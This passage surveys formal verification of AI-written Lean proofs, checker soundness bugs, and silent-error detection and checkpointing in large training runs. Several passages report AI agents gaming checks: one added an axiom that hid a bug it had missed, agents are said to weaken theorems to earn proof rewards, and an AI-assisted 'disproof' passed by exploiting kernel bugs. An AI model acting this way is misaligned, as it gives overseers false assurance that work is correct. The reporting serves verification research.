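In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so $a=b=c=0$ makes the statement false. This mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove the statement. Conditions that nothing can satisfy are more dangerous, because they make a theorem true whatever its conclusion. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark. If $3^x=5$, then $3^{x+2}=45$. Researchers gave an AI system the wrong answer, 51, and asked it to write the claim in Lean. The system made $x$ a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies $3^x=5$, the false claim became provable.

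The same thing could happen with an execution plan. If the conditions on the input require the batch size to be both odd and a multiple of 8, no input meets them, and the plan counts as equivalent to the model whatever the plan computes. An auditor can rule this out by finding one real input that meets every condition.

The xv6 project had a theorem with a similar flaw. It was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that the machine always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. They learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

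A reader also has to read the definitions behind a statement, and there may be many of them. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in the AI-written code behind the statement, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

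Sometimes the theorem proved formally isn't the one the paper advertises. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### Axioms and independent checkers

The auditor should then compile the proof rather than rely on someone else's report that it compiles. This can require a powerful machine. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, so he compiled it on one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also isolated the code from his system, since AI-written code can in theory delete files.

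Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Anything else on the list is an extra assumption, including `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author skip a proof. Anthropic reports that its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three. A tool called comparator also confirmed that the statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The list is worth checking every time, especially with AI-written proofs. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to verify one of xv6's file-system functions, the agent missed a bug in the function, changed the code, and added an axiom that hid the problem. One bad axiom can be enough to prove anything, as Certigrad's careless rule for $x/x$ showed.

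All of this assumes that Lean's proof-checking kernel works properly, which it failed to do in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" with no `sorry` in it. Openwall (2026) reports that Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it.

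Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, published a postmortem in August. According to passages quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. According to the release notes in Lean (2026), the bug arose because the kernel skipped part of its usual checking for certain data types nested inside others. The notes add that nanoda didn't share this bug. It had an unrelated one, and Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both.

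A second checker protects well against accidents, because an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger different bugs in two programs. It protects less well against an AI system that keeps trying until something passes. De Moura said of the episode, "This is going to keep happening." Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another kernel bug only days earlier. That bug did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator.

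In an October interview (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*), de Moura said that users can export Lean proofs to several checkers. Two of these now have correctness proofs of their own. An auditor should run current versions of more than one checker, and rerun them on old proofs whenever developers fix a kernel bug.

### Whether the model matches the running program

A valid proof of the right theorem can still describe a different program from the one that runs. In early 2026 an AI system converted zlib to Lean and proved the result correct, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented as something nobody had expected to be possible yet. One of the main theorems is that, for any data under a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original:

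$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d))=d.$$

A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so a reader has to look at the other theorems as well. The blog kirancodes.me reports that a Claude agent fuzzed the verified program for a weekend and found no memory errors in the proved code in 105 million runs. The agent did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unproved support code that every compiled Lean program needs. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems were also outside the proved code.

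The gap is wider when an AI system writes the model by reading the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that coordinates groups of servers. Claude largely reproduced the model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying algorithm. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

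Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code mechanically by fixed rules, so that correcting one rule corrects every translation that uses it. Proofs about compiled code avoid this translation but still need a model of the processor. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested theirs by running short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated chip, then proving that the model allowed each result they observed. Such tests can expose errors in a model but can't rule them out.

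### The dispute over specifications

Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification mainstream, because cheaper proofs let people verify more software and AI-written code gives them more reason to. Invalid proofs from the AI do no harm, because the checker rejects them and the AI tries again. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code. De Moura similarly looks forward to a stack of verified software.

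Kleppmann also called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, but Kumar got one past it less than eight months later. This is embarrassing but doesn't weaken the argument much. A kernel bug invalidates only the proofs that exploit it, and people can recheck the others once it is fixed.

Google DeepMind's work on Signal, the encrypted messaging service, may be the optimists' best evidence. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's unmodified code, down to the machine instructions. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, so a reviewer needs to read about one line in 250. Some of those 26,000 lines describe the processor, and other projects could reuse them.

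Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, agree that AI has made it possible to verify new targets and finds real bugs, but they think the hard part is now deciding what to prove. An agent rewarded for successful proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem. In one study they cite, 89.5% of the statements an agent wrote in Lean compiled, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Having another AI system review the statements only partly helps, since AI judges in a different study missed a quarter of the bad specifications.

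The phrase "formally verified" can also imply more than has been proved. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a computation ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, later explained that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about verification but gains little confidence in a system from hearing it called verified, because people use the word for so many different things.

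Another complaint, which has some merit, is that formal code can be bad code. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for every line of the kernel, compared with 27 for seL4. Excluding boilerplate, about 7% of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from failed early attempts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents wrote file-system specifications in terms of raw disk blocks, and the proofs became unmanageable until the researchers made the agents use files and directories instead. But Buzzard judged the Fermat proof robust enough for others to build on.

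Clumsy definitions are worse than clumsy proofs, because people have to read the definitions to know what a theorem means. A clumsy proof is mostly a nuisance, since it takes longer to check but can't make the theorem false.

For much of a training stack, the specification is fairly short. An all-reduce should give every participant the sum, and a restored checkpoint should equal the saved one. The optimists seem to have the better case here, because producing the proof was always most of the effort. Someone still has to decide how much rounding error an all-reduce may introduce and what should happen if a participant disappears halfway through. The critics' case is much stronger for the trained model's behaviour, which nobody knows how to specify in full.

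## Testing and monitoring what has not been proved

Nobody has proved that all the software behind a large training run is correct, so engineers test it beforehand and monitor the run once it starts. They mostly watch the loss, which can fall smoothly while something is badly wrong.

### Why a falling loss is weak evidence

When Wen and colleagues loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into a training framework, the loading code swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each of 32 experts. The matrices are square, so no shape check caught the mistake. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correctly loaded model. The loss still fell, because training improves a damaged model too. Someone who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed the error at once, but it could not be detected from the downward trend alone.

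Sometimes the values look normal as well. In 2022 Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, an open language model, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Tensor parallelism split the large layers but left the small normalization layers whole, with a copy on every GPU. These copies should have stayed identical, but the optimizer clipped their gradients (scaled down the ones that were too large) on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. Developers noticed only after ten days, while investigating another error, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, *Training with Confidence*, 2025). When Jiang and colleagues recreated the bug in a small model, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the test loss by 4.7%.

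The loss also combines so many calculations that a small error barely changes it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe a thousand-GPU run at ByteDance in which a PyTorch kernel corrupted a few rows of a gradient. On the next step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by 0.00001. Experts spent five days on the problem without tracing it to the kernel, which had contained the bug for seven years.

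Diagnosis is slow even when a failure is obvious. Wen and colleagues take their figures from *L4* (2025), a study of one company's training platform. Engineers there needed 34.7 hours on average to diagnose an escalated failure, and more than a day in 41.9% of cases. In a sample of 428 failures, 89.9% required manual log analysis. *L4* also presents a tool that picks out log lines that point to a fault, though a silent error may leave none. When the tool lists five suspect machines, the faulty one is among them about 80% of the time.

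Engineers can get stronger evidence by comparing more specific quantities, such as one layer's gradient, with values known to be right. To do this, they have to find values they can trust and decide how large a difference is too large.

### Comparing one step with an unsplit run

TTrace, a system from researchers at New York University and Amazon, compares a split program with a version of the same model that runs on one GPU:

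1. TTrace runs the single-GPU program twice, the second time after randomly changing the inputs by about the size of one rounding error. The difference between these runs gives a threshold for each intermediate array.
2. The developer annotates the model to show how the split program divides each array.
3. Both programs run one training step with the same starting parameters and data. TTrace records arrays from the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer's update.
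4. TTrace joins the pieces from different GPUs, checks for gaps and overlaps, and compares each whole array with its counterpart.
5. If they differ too much, TTrace repeats the comparison but gives each module the same fresh input in both programs. Errors then can't spread from one module to the next, so the faulty module stands out.

To compare an array $A$ from the single-GPU run with its counterpart $B$, TTrace computes the relative error

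$$\frac{\|A-B\|}{\|A\|},$$

where $\|A\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If $A=(3,4)$ and $B=(3,4.05)$, the error is $0.05/5$, or 1%.

Rounding errors can grow in the backward pass too. According to a theorem in *TTrace*, the expected relative error in the gradient of layer $l$, in a model with $L$ layers, is at most of the order of

$$C^{\,L+1-l}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of one rounding error and $C$ bounds how much each layer magnifies an error in the backward pass. The theorem assumes that $C$ is close to 1, but small differences matter. By the time an error reaches the first of 128 layers, it has grown by a factor of about 3.6 if $C=1.01$ and about 500 if $C=1.05$. Engineers can measure this growth by running the model with slightly changed inputs instead of guessing $C$.

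TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that the team recreated from Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library. It also found three new bugs in the latest releases at the time, and NVIDIA confirmed all three. One of the known bugs selected the wrong embeddings for some tokens. This caused large errors in the first few layers, but later layers removed much of the error, which helps explain why the bug took thousands of steps to show up in the loss. A 3% gap in the loss took 6 hours and 40 minutes to appear, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds.

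The reference has to run on one GPU, so the team used models small enough to fit. They could store some of a larger model's data in the computer's main memory, but the model would run more slowly, and the code that moves the data might have bugs of its own.

### Thresholds or identical bits

Zhou and colleagues object to thresholds because a small difference can be harmless in one array and a sign of a serious bug in another. They tried TTrace on 20 bugs from ByteDance's production systems. Only four had a version that could run on one GPU, so the team supplied multi-GPU references for the rest. TTrace flagged 11 of the 20. It missed bugs that corrupted only a few numbers, because the differences stayed below the threshold. Recording whole arrays also changed the program's timing enough to make some race conditions harder to reproduce.

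OpGuard requires two runs to match bit for bit. Engineers first remove harmless variation by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the choice of kernels and the order in which each all-reduce adds its numbers. OpGuard then computes a short fingerprint of the arrays entering and leaving each operation and reports the first operation whose fingerprints differ between the two runs.

Reliable records exist for 11 of the bugs. Engineers had taken between 4 hours and 14 days to diagnose these by hand, and they estimated that OpGuard reduced this to between 5 and 30 minutes. This is a big improvement, though the comparison overstates it somewhat, because the manual times start when someone opened a ticket, while the OpGuard times cover only inspecting and confirming its result.

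OpGuard's usual mode slows training by 25% to 45%, so engineers use it to investigate a suspect run. They need a reference run that does its arithmetic in the same order. When the two runs split the model differently, a special mode performs the unsplit calculation in both.

### Learning rules from correct runs

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which learns rules from example programs that train correctly, then checks a new run against those rules while it is in progress. They call the rules training invariants. TrainCheck doesn't need a second run alongside the one it monitors.

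To learn a rule that would catch the BLOOM bug, TrainCheck starts with the hypothesis that parameter arrays on different GPUs are equal. In a correct run with tensor parallelism, 38 pairs of arrays differed for every pair that matched, because most layers were split across GPUs. A statistical method would have discarded the hypothesis, but TrainCheck looks for a condition that separates the matching pairs from the others.

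TrainCheck first lists what all the matching pairs have in common. For example, both arrays in each pair are stored on GPUs, and the program labels both as unsplit. TrainCheck drops the first condition because it also holds for the failing pairs. The second holds only for the matching pairs, so the rule becomes that unsplit parameters must be equal on every GPU in the tensor-parallel group. If no condition separates the matching pairs from the failing ones, TrainCheck discards the guess.

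Other rules concern the order of events. For instance, a program should clear the old gradients before each backward pass, and an optimizer step should change the parameters. Learning such rules takes little computing power. TrainCheck learned the BLOOM rule from a run on two GPUs, and no example run needed more than four GPUs or 100 steps.

Jiang and colleagues recreated 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training step of the fault. In their version of the BLOOM bug, clipping first went wrong in step 2 and TrainCheck reported it in step 3. Monitors that looked for unusual changes in the loss, accuracy and size of the gradient caught only two of the 20. The two errors TrainCheck missed were a bug that ended training early by miscalculating the number of steps and another that corrupted a checkpoint.

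TrainCheck's success depends on having suitable examples. When the team gave it five randomly chosen tutorials, it caught an average of 76% of the 18 errors it had caught before. One of those errors involved a mixture-of-experts model, and only one of the 15 tutorials available for its framework trained such a model.

TrainCheck's false-alarm rate stayed below 2% on programs without known bugs when it had learned from five or six similar programs. Developers may still have to sort through many alarms. In one faulty run, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 48 were irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant ones arose only because the example program used a setting that the new program didn't.

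TrainCheck can produce about 3,000 rules from six example programs, so the team selected 100 to check during training. These checks usually slowed training by less than 2%, though one very small model took 1.6 times as long. To save space, TrainCheck stores only a hash of each array, so it can detect a difference of 0.00000001 between two copies but can't measure the size of the difference. It also doesn't work with code compiled by `torch.compile` and can't monitor operations inside GPU kernels, which is a serious limitation for large runs.

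Checks run before training need less computation but catch fewer real errors. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents 18 checks that need only a model and one batch. They test, for example, whether every parameter receives a gradient and whether one item's result depends on the others in the batch. The checks caught 78% of the bugs deliberately inserted in 191 models from families that Gwardys had not used during development. But only three of the 18 real errors in TrainCheck's public collection were of a kind that such checks could catch.

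### Checking each stage against an independent reference

TTrace and TrainCheck both rely on other training code for their idea of correct behaviour. Wen and colleagues argue that this is risky for a newly released model. When a framework first supports the model, every run and every setting uses the same new code, so two runs can agree on the same mistake. Amazon's system, Plumbline, compares each stage with something that the code under test did not produce:

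- For the training data, Plumbline uses the model's official template and tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens). The tokens must match exactly, and so must the choice of which tokens count towards the loss.
- Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every parameter with an invalid value. If the loading code skips a parameter, the invalid value remains.
- Plumbline recalculates the loss and the optimizer's update in higher precision.
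- To check the export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero. This should change nothing, so the exported parameters must equal the original ones bit for bit.

Gradients can't match exactly because of rounding. Plumbline runs one training step on the first few layers of the model, with their real parameters, and compares the gradients with those from the implementation released with the model. For the models in the study, this was Hugging Face's code, running on a CPU in 32-bit arithmetic. For each component, such as attention or the experts, Plumbline computes

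$$s=\frac{\|g-g_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|},$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. The component fails if

$$s>4\max(F_1,F_2).$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are noise floors, or differences that occur even without a bug. $F_1$ is the relative difference between two runs of the framework with the same settings. $F_2$ is the relative difference between the reference's results in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic.

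Suppose $F_1$ is 0.4% and $F_2$ is 1%. The limit is $4\times1\%=4\%$, so a component with a 3% error passes and one with a 5% error fails. The limit uses the larger floor because a deterministic framework has $F_1=0$, and a limit based on $F_1$ alone would reject correct 16-bit results because of ordinary rounding.

The factor of 4 fits the team's measurements on three models. The error was at most 3.44 times the larger floor in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times that floor in steps that failed because of a known defect. The second figure leaves out any defect small enough to pass, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

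### What Plumbline found

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline on five models in three frameworks. A coding agent chose and ran the checks but could not change the pass criteria, and a person confirmed each problem. The team grouped the 61 problems, 32 of them silent, into seven failure patterns.

| Failure pattern | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differ from the official release | 12 | 11 | The loss left out the token that ends a reply |
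| Layers fail when split, given several documents packed together, or run with other kernels | 14 | 6 | Some gradients were eight times too large |
| Failures depend on the length of the text | 9 | 1 | Memory use grew with the square of the length |
| Optimizer updates are lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 | Rounding cancelled most updates |
| The resumed state differs from the checkpoint | 5 | 5 | The optimizer lost its step count |
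| Conversion changes the model | 10 | 5 | Expert matrices had rows and columns swapped |
| Jobs on several machines hang or fail to start | 4 | 0 | The first step never finished |

The missing token was in GLM-5.3-Flash. The loss still covered the rest of each reply and fell as usual, but the model was not learning when to stop. A test of the split layers would not have caught this, because the layers were working correctly on the wrong training targets.

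When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was split across eight GPUs, the gradients for some normalization parameters were eight times too large. Each GPU already had the full gradient for these parameters, but the program performed another all-reduce, which added the eight copies together. The loss still fell because these parameters are a small part of the model.

The updates were lost because the optimizer stored the parameters only in BF16. With AdamW, an update is usually about as large as the learning rate, which here was 0.000005. Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000005 to a parameter of 0.01 and rounding leaves it unchanged. In the team's sample, 92% of the parameters that should have changed in a step stayed the same, although the loss looked normal.

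Plumbline also briefly trains complete models to check that training is stable. These runs were the first to reveal 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of those was silent. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were present in runs that passed, which is strong evidence against treating a stable run as a correct one.

### What these checks miss

A comparison can't reveal a mistake that the reference shares, such as a bug in code that both the framework and the reference run. Plumbline normally uses Hugging Face code as its reference for gradients, and Emerge found an error in that library's version of GPT-2. Sometimes no reference exists. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation when Wen and colleagues tested it, so Plumbline produced no result for its layers.

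A tolerance also lets small faults through. Suppose a component's gradient has 1,000 entries of equal size and a bug sets one of them to zero. The relative error is $\sqrt{1/1000}$, about 3.2%, so the component passes under the 4% limit from the example above. Yet one parameter receives no gradient from the loss. Comparing gradients over smaller groups of parameters would make this bug easier to detect, but random differences would cause more false alarms.

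Testing a few layers for one step can miss faults that appear only with the whole model's depth, its full memory use or thousands of steps. The corrupted gradient at ByteDance occurred only with rare patterns of tokens, and nobody noticed a problem until after step 3,000. Plumbline's runs with complete models cover some of these cases, but its main runs last only 100 steps.

A smaller replay may not reproduce the fault. Zhou and colleagues describe a failure on 1,024 machines that disappeared when they repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine that caused it was not among them. TrainCheck has the advantage of monitoring the real run, but it can report only violations of rules it has learned.

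### Cost and coverage compared with a proof

| Method | What it covers | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Every input to one execution plan, in exact arithmetic | 8 hours on one server for Llama 3 405B | Rounding, kernels and the program generated from the plan |
| TTrace | The values in one real training step | 54 seconds in one example, plus annotations | Models too large for the reference |
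| TrainCheck | The real run, as far as its rules apply | Usually under 2% more training time | Compiled code and the inside of kernels |
| Plumbline | Stages from the training data to the exported model | Many short tests and runs, on up to 128 GPUs | Long runs and models without a reference |

The proof is worth the computation. It takes eight hours on one server, compared with months of training on thousands of GPUs, and it rules out splitting errors that a test with the wrong inputs might miss. The bigger obstacle is that many frameworks don't produce an execution plan that TrainVerify can check. TTrace needs annotations too, but connecting it to Megatron-LM took fewer than ten lines of code.

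Most silent errors also arise outside the plan for splitting the work. Jiang and colleagues studied 88 silent errors and traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the framework, 12% to mathematical operations, 12% to hardware and 8% to compilers. A proof that the work is split correctly mainly addresses some of the framework errors. An engineer with a verified plan should still compare a real training step with a reference, since that also tests the kernels, the rounding and the generated program.

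## Saving and restoring a run after a crash

Even a correct program stops when the machine running it fails. In ordinary synchronous training, the GPUs wait for one another at every step, so one failed GPU stops them all. Engineers replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint into every GPU and repeat the steps run since it was saved. This works well on tens of thousands of GPUs, but on a hundred thousand, recovery could take up more than half of the running time.

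### Why large runs fail more often

If one machine fails every $m$ hours on average, $n$ machines together fail $n$ times as often, and the mean time between failures is

$$M=\frac{m}{n}.$$

In a cluster of identical components, the average time between failures is the average for one component divided by the number of components. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, prove that this holds for any statistical pattern of failures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FFTrainer*, put the average time between failures for most commodity GPUs at 80,000 hours or more, which is about nine years. If 16,000 GPUs each last 80,000 hours on average, one fails about every five hours, not counting failures in the network, storage or software.

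Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was somewhat worse. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days and that 419 of these interruptions were unexpected. That is one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours between hardware failures for the same run, but that figure seems to come from dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.

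Meta's more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs in a server, the job stopped about nine times a day, or once every 2.6 hours. The rate per server was about 40% lower than for Llama 3, so a job twice the size stopped only slightly more often. As mentioned earlier, 78% of the unexpected interruptions came from hardware. Salpekar and colleagues list these as the most common causes:

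| Cause | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links, such as drives and GPUs | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU arithmetic | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 6.2% |

Even so, the job spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training.

Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but their own data imply one about every 50 minutes. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 12,500 servers would fail about 29 times a day. They call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't explain the difference.

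The figure may come from an older Meta cluster. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from two clusters. The larger one had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have a failure every 17.7 minutes, which matches the figure almost exactly. The smaller cluster had 2.34 failures per 1,000 servers per day, close to the rate of the recent job.

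A failure rate measured on one cluster poorly predicts the rate on another. On the larger of the two clusters, the rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 over the year, as a handful of servers developed bad network links and engineers fixed a driver bug. Kokolis and colleagues also found 40 servers that repeatedly caused failures but passed the routine health checks. Detecting such servers cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%.

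### Where the recovery time goes

Recovery also takes longer on a larger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues timed each part of a restart on up to 98,000 GPUs:

- Finding replacement machines takes up to five minutes if the whole job goes back to the scheduler. Keeping a few machines in reserve makes this much faster.
- Rebuilding the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
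- Starting PyTorch, loading the checkpoint and checking the machines' health takes about the same time at every size.
- The first step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program has to compile code and fetch its first batches of data.

The team did a lot of work to shorten these steps, but a restart at full scale still took up to ten minutes. The times vary a good deal, and the team couldn't afford to repeat the largest experiments.

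If the run stops for ten minutes out of every 18, only 44% of the time is left for training. Meta uses this figure to argue for continuing without the failed machines. With a failure every 50 minutes, 80% is left, which makes the argument considerably weaker.

### What a checkpoint has to hold

To continue as if nothing had happened, a run needs more than the model:

- the weights, which are the model's parameters;
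- the optimizer state, including its running averages and its count of steps;
- the state of the random-number generators, which may decide the order of the data or which values a layer randomly sets to zero;
- the position in the training data;
- the learning-rate schedule and the run's place in it.

The optimizer state is usually the largest part of a checkpoint. Han and colleagues count two bytes per parameter for the weights that the GPUs compute with, and another 12 for a more precise copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the total is about 5.7 terabytes.

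A restore that leaves something out rarely causes an error message. Amazon's Plumbline, for example, found an optimizer that lost its step count when a run resumed. Adam's averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ is the step count and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are typically 0.9 and 0.999. After many thousands of steps, both divisors are practically 1. If a restore keeps the averages but starts $t$ again from 1, the first average becomes 10 times too large and the second 1,000 times. Adam divides the first by the square root of the second, so the next update has only

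$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx 0.32$$

of its proper size. The updates stay too small for a few thousand steps, but the loss can still fall throughout.

Losing the data position is just as hard to notice. The model trains on some texts twice or skips others. Meta requires a run to use every batch exactly once, so its system records each GPU's position in the data after every step, but saves the much larger weights only every 100 steps. In reinforcement learning, other machines may keep generating text while the program that updates the model restarts, but *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this program still needs its own training state and its position in the data.

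### Why every part must come from the same step

Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by $a$ on one machine and then by $b$ on another, and the correct result is 6 times the input. One checkpoint has $a=2$ and $b=3$, and a later one has $a=3$ and $b=2$, so both are correct. If a restore takes $a$ from the later checkpoint and $b$ from the earlier one, the model multiplies its input by 9, even though each machine has loaded a valid file.

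Real parameters change much less from one step to the next, so mixing parameters from neighbouring steps does less damage and is harder to notice. The small files matter too, because if a restart combined the weights from step 1,200 with the data position from step 1,257, the model would never train on the 57 batches in between.

Machines finish saving at different times, so they need a way to restart from the same step. In TierCheck, each machine uploads its part of the checkpoint and then writes a marker. A coordinator checks for all the markers before it records the checkpoint as complete, and a restart ignores any checkpoint without that record. After a crash, each process reports the latest full checkpoint it can still load, and they all load the earliest one reported.

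TierCheck deletes older checkpoint data only after every machine's part of the new checkpoint has reached permanent storage. Otherwise, a fast machine could save step 200 and delete its older data while slower machines are still uploading their parts. If the fast machine then crashed, the run might have to go back further than necessary.

*LayerCheck* (2026) deliberately breaks the same-step rule by allowing each layer to be restored from its own most recent save, so different layers can come from different steps. This reduces the amount of data to write, but a model restored from mixed steps never existed during the run. *LayerCheck* aims to preserve the quality of the final model, which is a weaker guarantee than restoring an actual state of the run.

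When ByteDance's engineers restart a run to install faster code, they sometimes test the restore by going back several steps and checking that the repeated losses match the old ones bit for bit. A missing step count or a wrong data position would normally cause an immediate mismatch. The test requires a deterministic program.

### How often to save

Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after a crash. John Young published the standard way to balance the two in 1974. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation.

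Let $s$ be the time that training stops for each save, $T$ the interval between saves, $M$ the mean time between failures and $R$ the recovery time. Between two failures the run saves about $M/T$ times, which costs $sM/T$. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so the run repeats $T/2$ of work. Recovery then takes $R$. Dividing the total by $M$ gives the share of time lost:

$$\text{loss}(T)=\frac{s}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}+\frac{R}{M}.$$

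The loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{s}{T^2}+\frac{1}{2M}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T=\sqrt{2sM}.$$

The recovery time doesn't affect the best interval, because the run pays it after every failure however often it saves. At the best interval, saving and repeating work cost the same amount. For a save that stops training for 30 seconds and a recovery of ten minutes, the formula gives:

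| | Failure every 3 hours | Failure every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 13 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Lost to saving | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| Lost to repeated work | 3.7% | 11.8% |
| Lost to recovery | 5.6% | 55.6% |
| Total | 13% | 79% |

Engineers don't need to use the exact best interval. In the three-hour case, saving twice as often as the formula recommends doubles the time spent saving but halves the repeated work, and the total share of time lost rises by only about two percentage points.

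The 79% figure is unrealistic as a forecast. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) warns that such formulas are valid only if saving and recovery are short compared with the time between failures, and ten minutes is not short compared with the 18 minutes between failures here. The estimate counts the time of a full recovery for every failure, but many failures would happen while the run was still recovering from the previous one, and those would lose only the part of the recovery already done.

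Aupy and colleagues also give an exact formula for failures that strike at random at a constant average rate. If another failure can interrupt a recovery, then

$$\frac{\text{total time}}{\text{useful time}}=M\,e^{R/M}\,\frac{e^{T/M}-1}{T-s},$$

where $T$ now includes the save itself. With the best choice of $T$, this gives a loss of about 12% in the three-hour case, so the simple estimate was good there. In the 18-minute case it gives about 55%. That is far better than 79%, but the run would still spend more than half its time on something other than new training.

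The formula also shows which improvements are worth making. Many systems pause training only while they copy the state out of the GPU, then write it to storage in the background. Saxena and colleagues put this pause at seconds and the full save at several minutes. By the simple estimate, cutting the pause from 30 seconds to one reduces the time lost to saving and repeated work to 1.4% in the three-hour case and about 4% in the 18-minute case. It does not change the recovery loss.

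If each save pauses the run for one second and a failure occurs every three hours, the best interval between saves is under two and a half minutes. A background save that needs several minutes to reach storage can't keep up. Most newer systems therefore save to memory and also try to speed up recovery.

### Copies in other machines' memory

Wan and colleagues' ByteRobust system saves the training state after every step. Each GPU copies its part into its own server's main memory and sends another copy to a different server when the training network is idle. In a test on 16,384 GPUs, training stopped for 0.02 seconds per save and ran at 99% of its normal speed. With Megatron-LM's ordinary blocking save after every step, it stopped for 13 seconds each time and ran at 43%.

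If a job hangs and the cause isn't obvious, ByteRobust removes a whole group of servers that work closely together, even though usually only one or two of them are faulty. A copy inside the same group would be lost with the original, so ByteRobust stores it on a server outside the group.

FFTrainer, by Zhao and colleagues, reduces the amount of data to copy. All replicas hold the same weights, so the weights survive the loss of one replica. FFTrainer copies only the state that no other machine has, and sends it to a neighbouring machine after every step. If a crash leaves some machines one step ahead of others, the machines go back to the latest step they all have. FFTrainer keeps the last two versions of the optimizer state so that they can do this.

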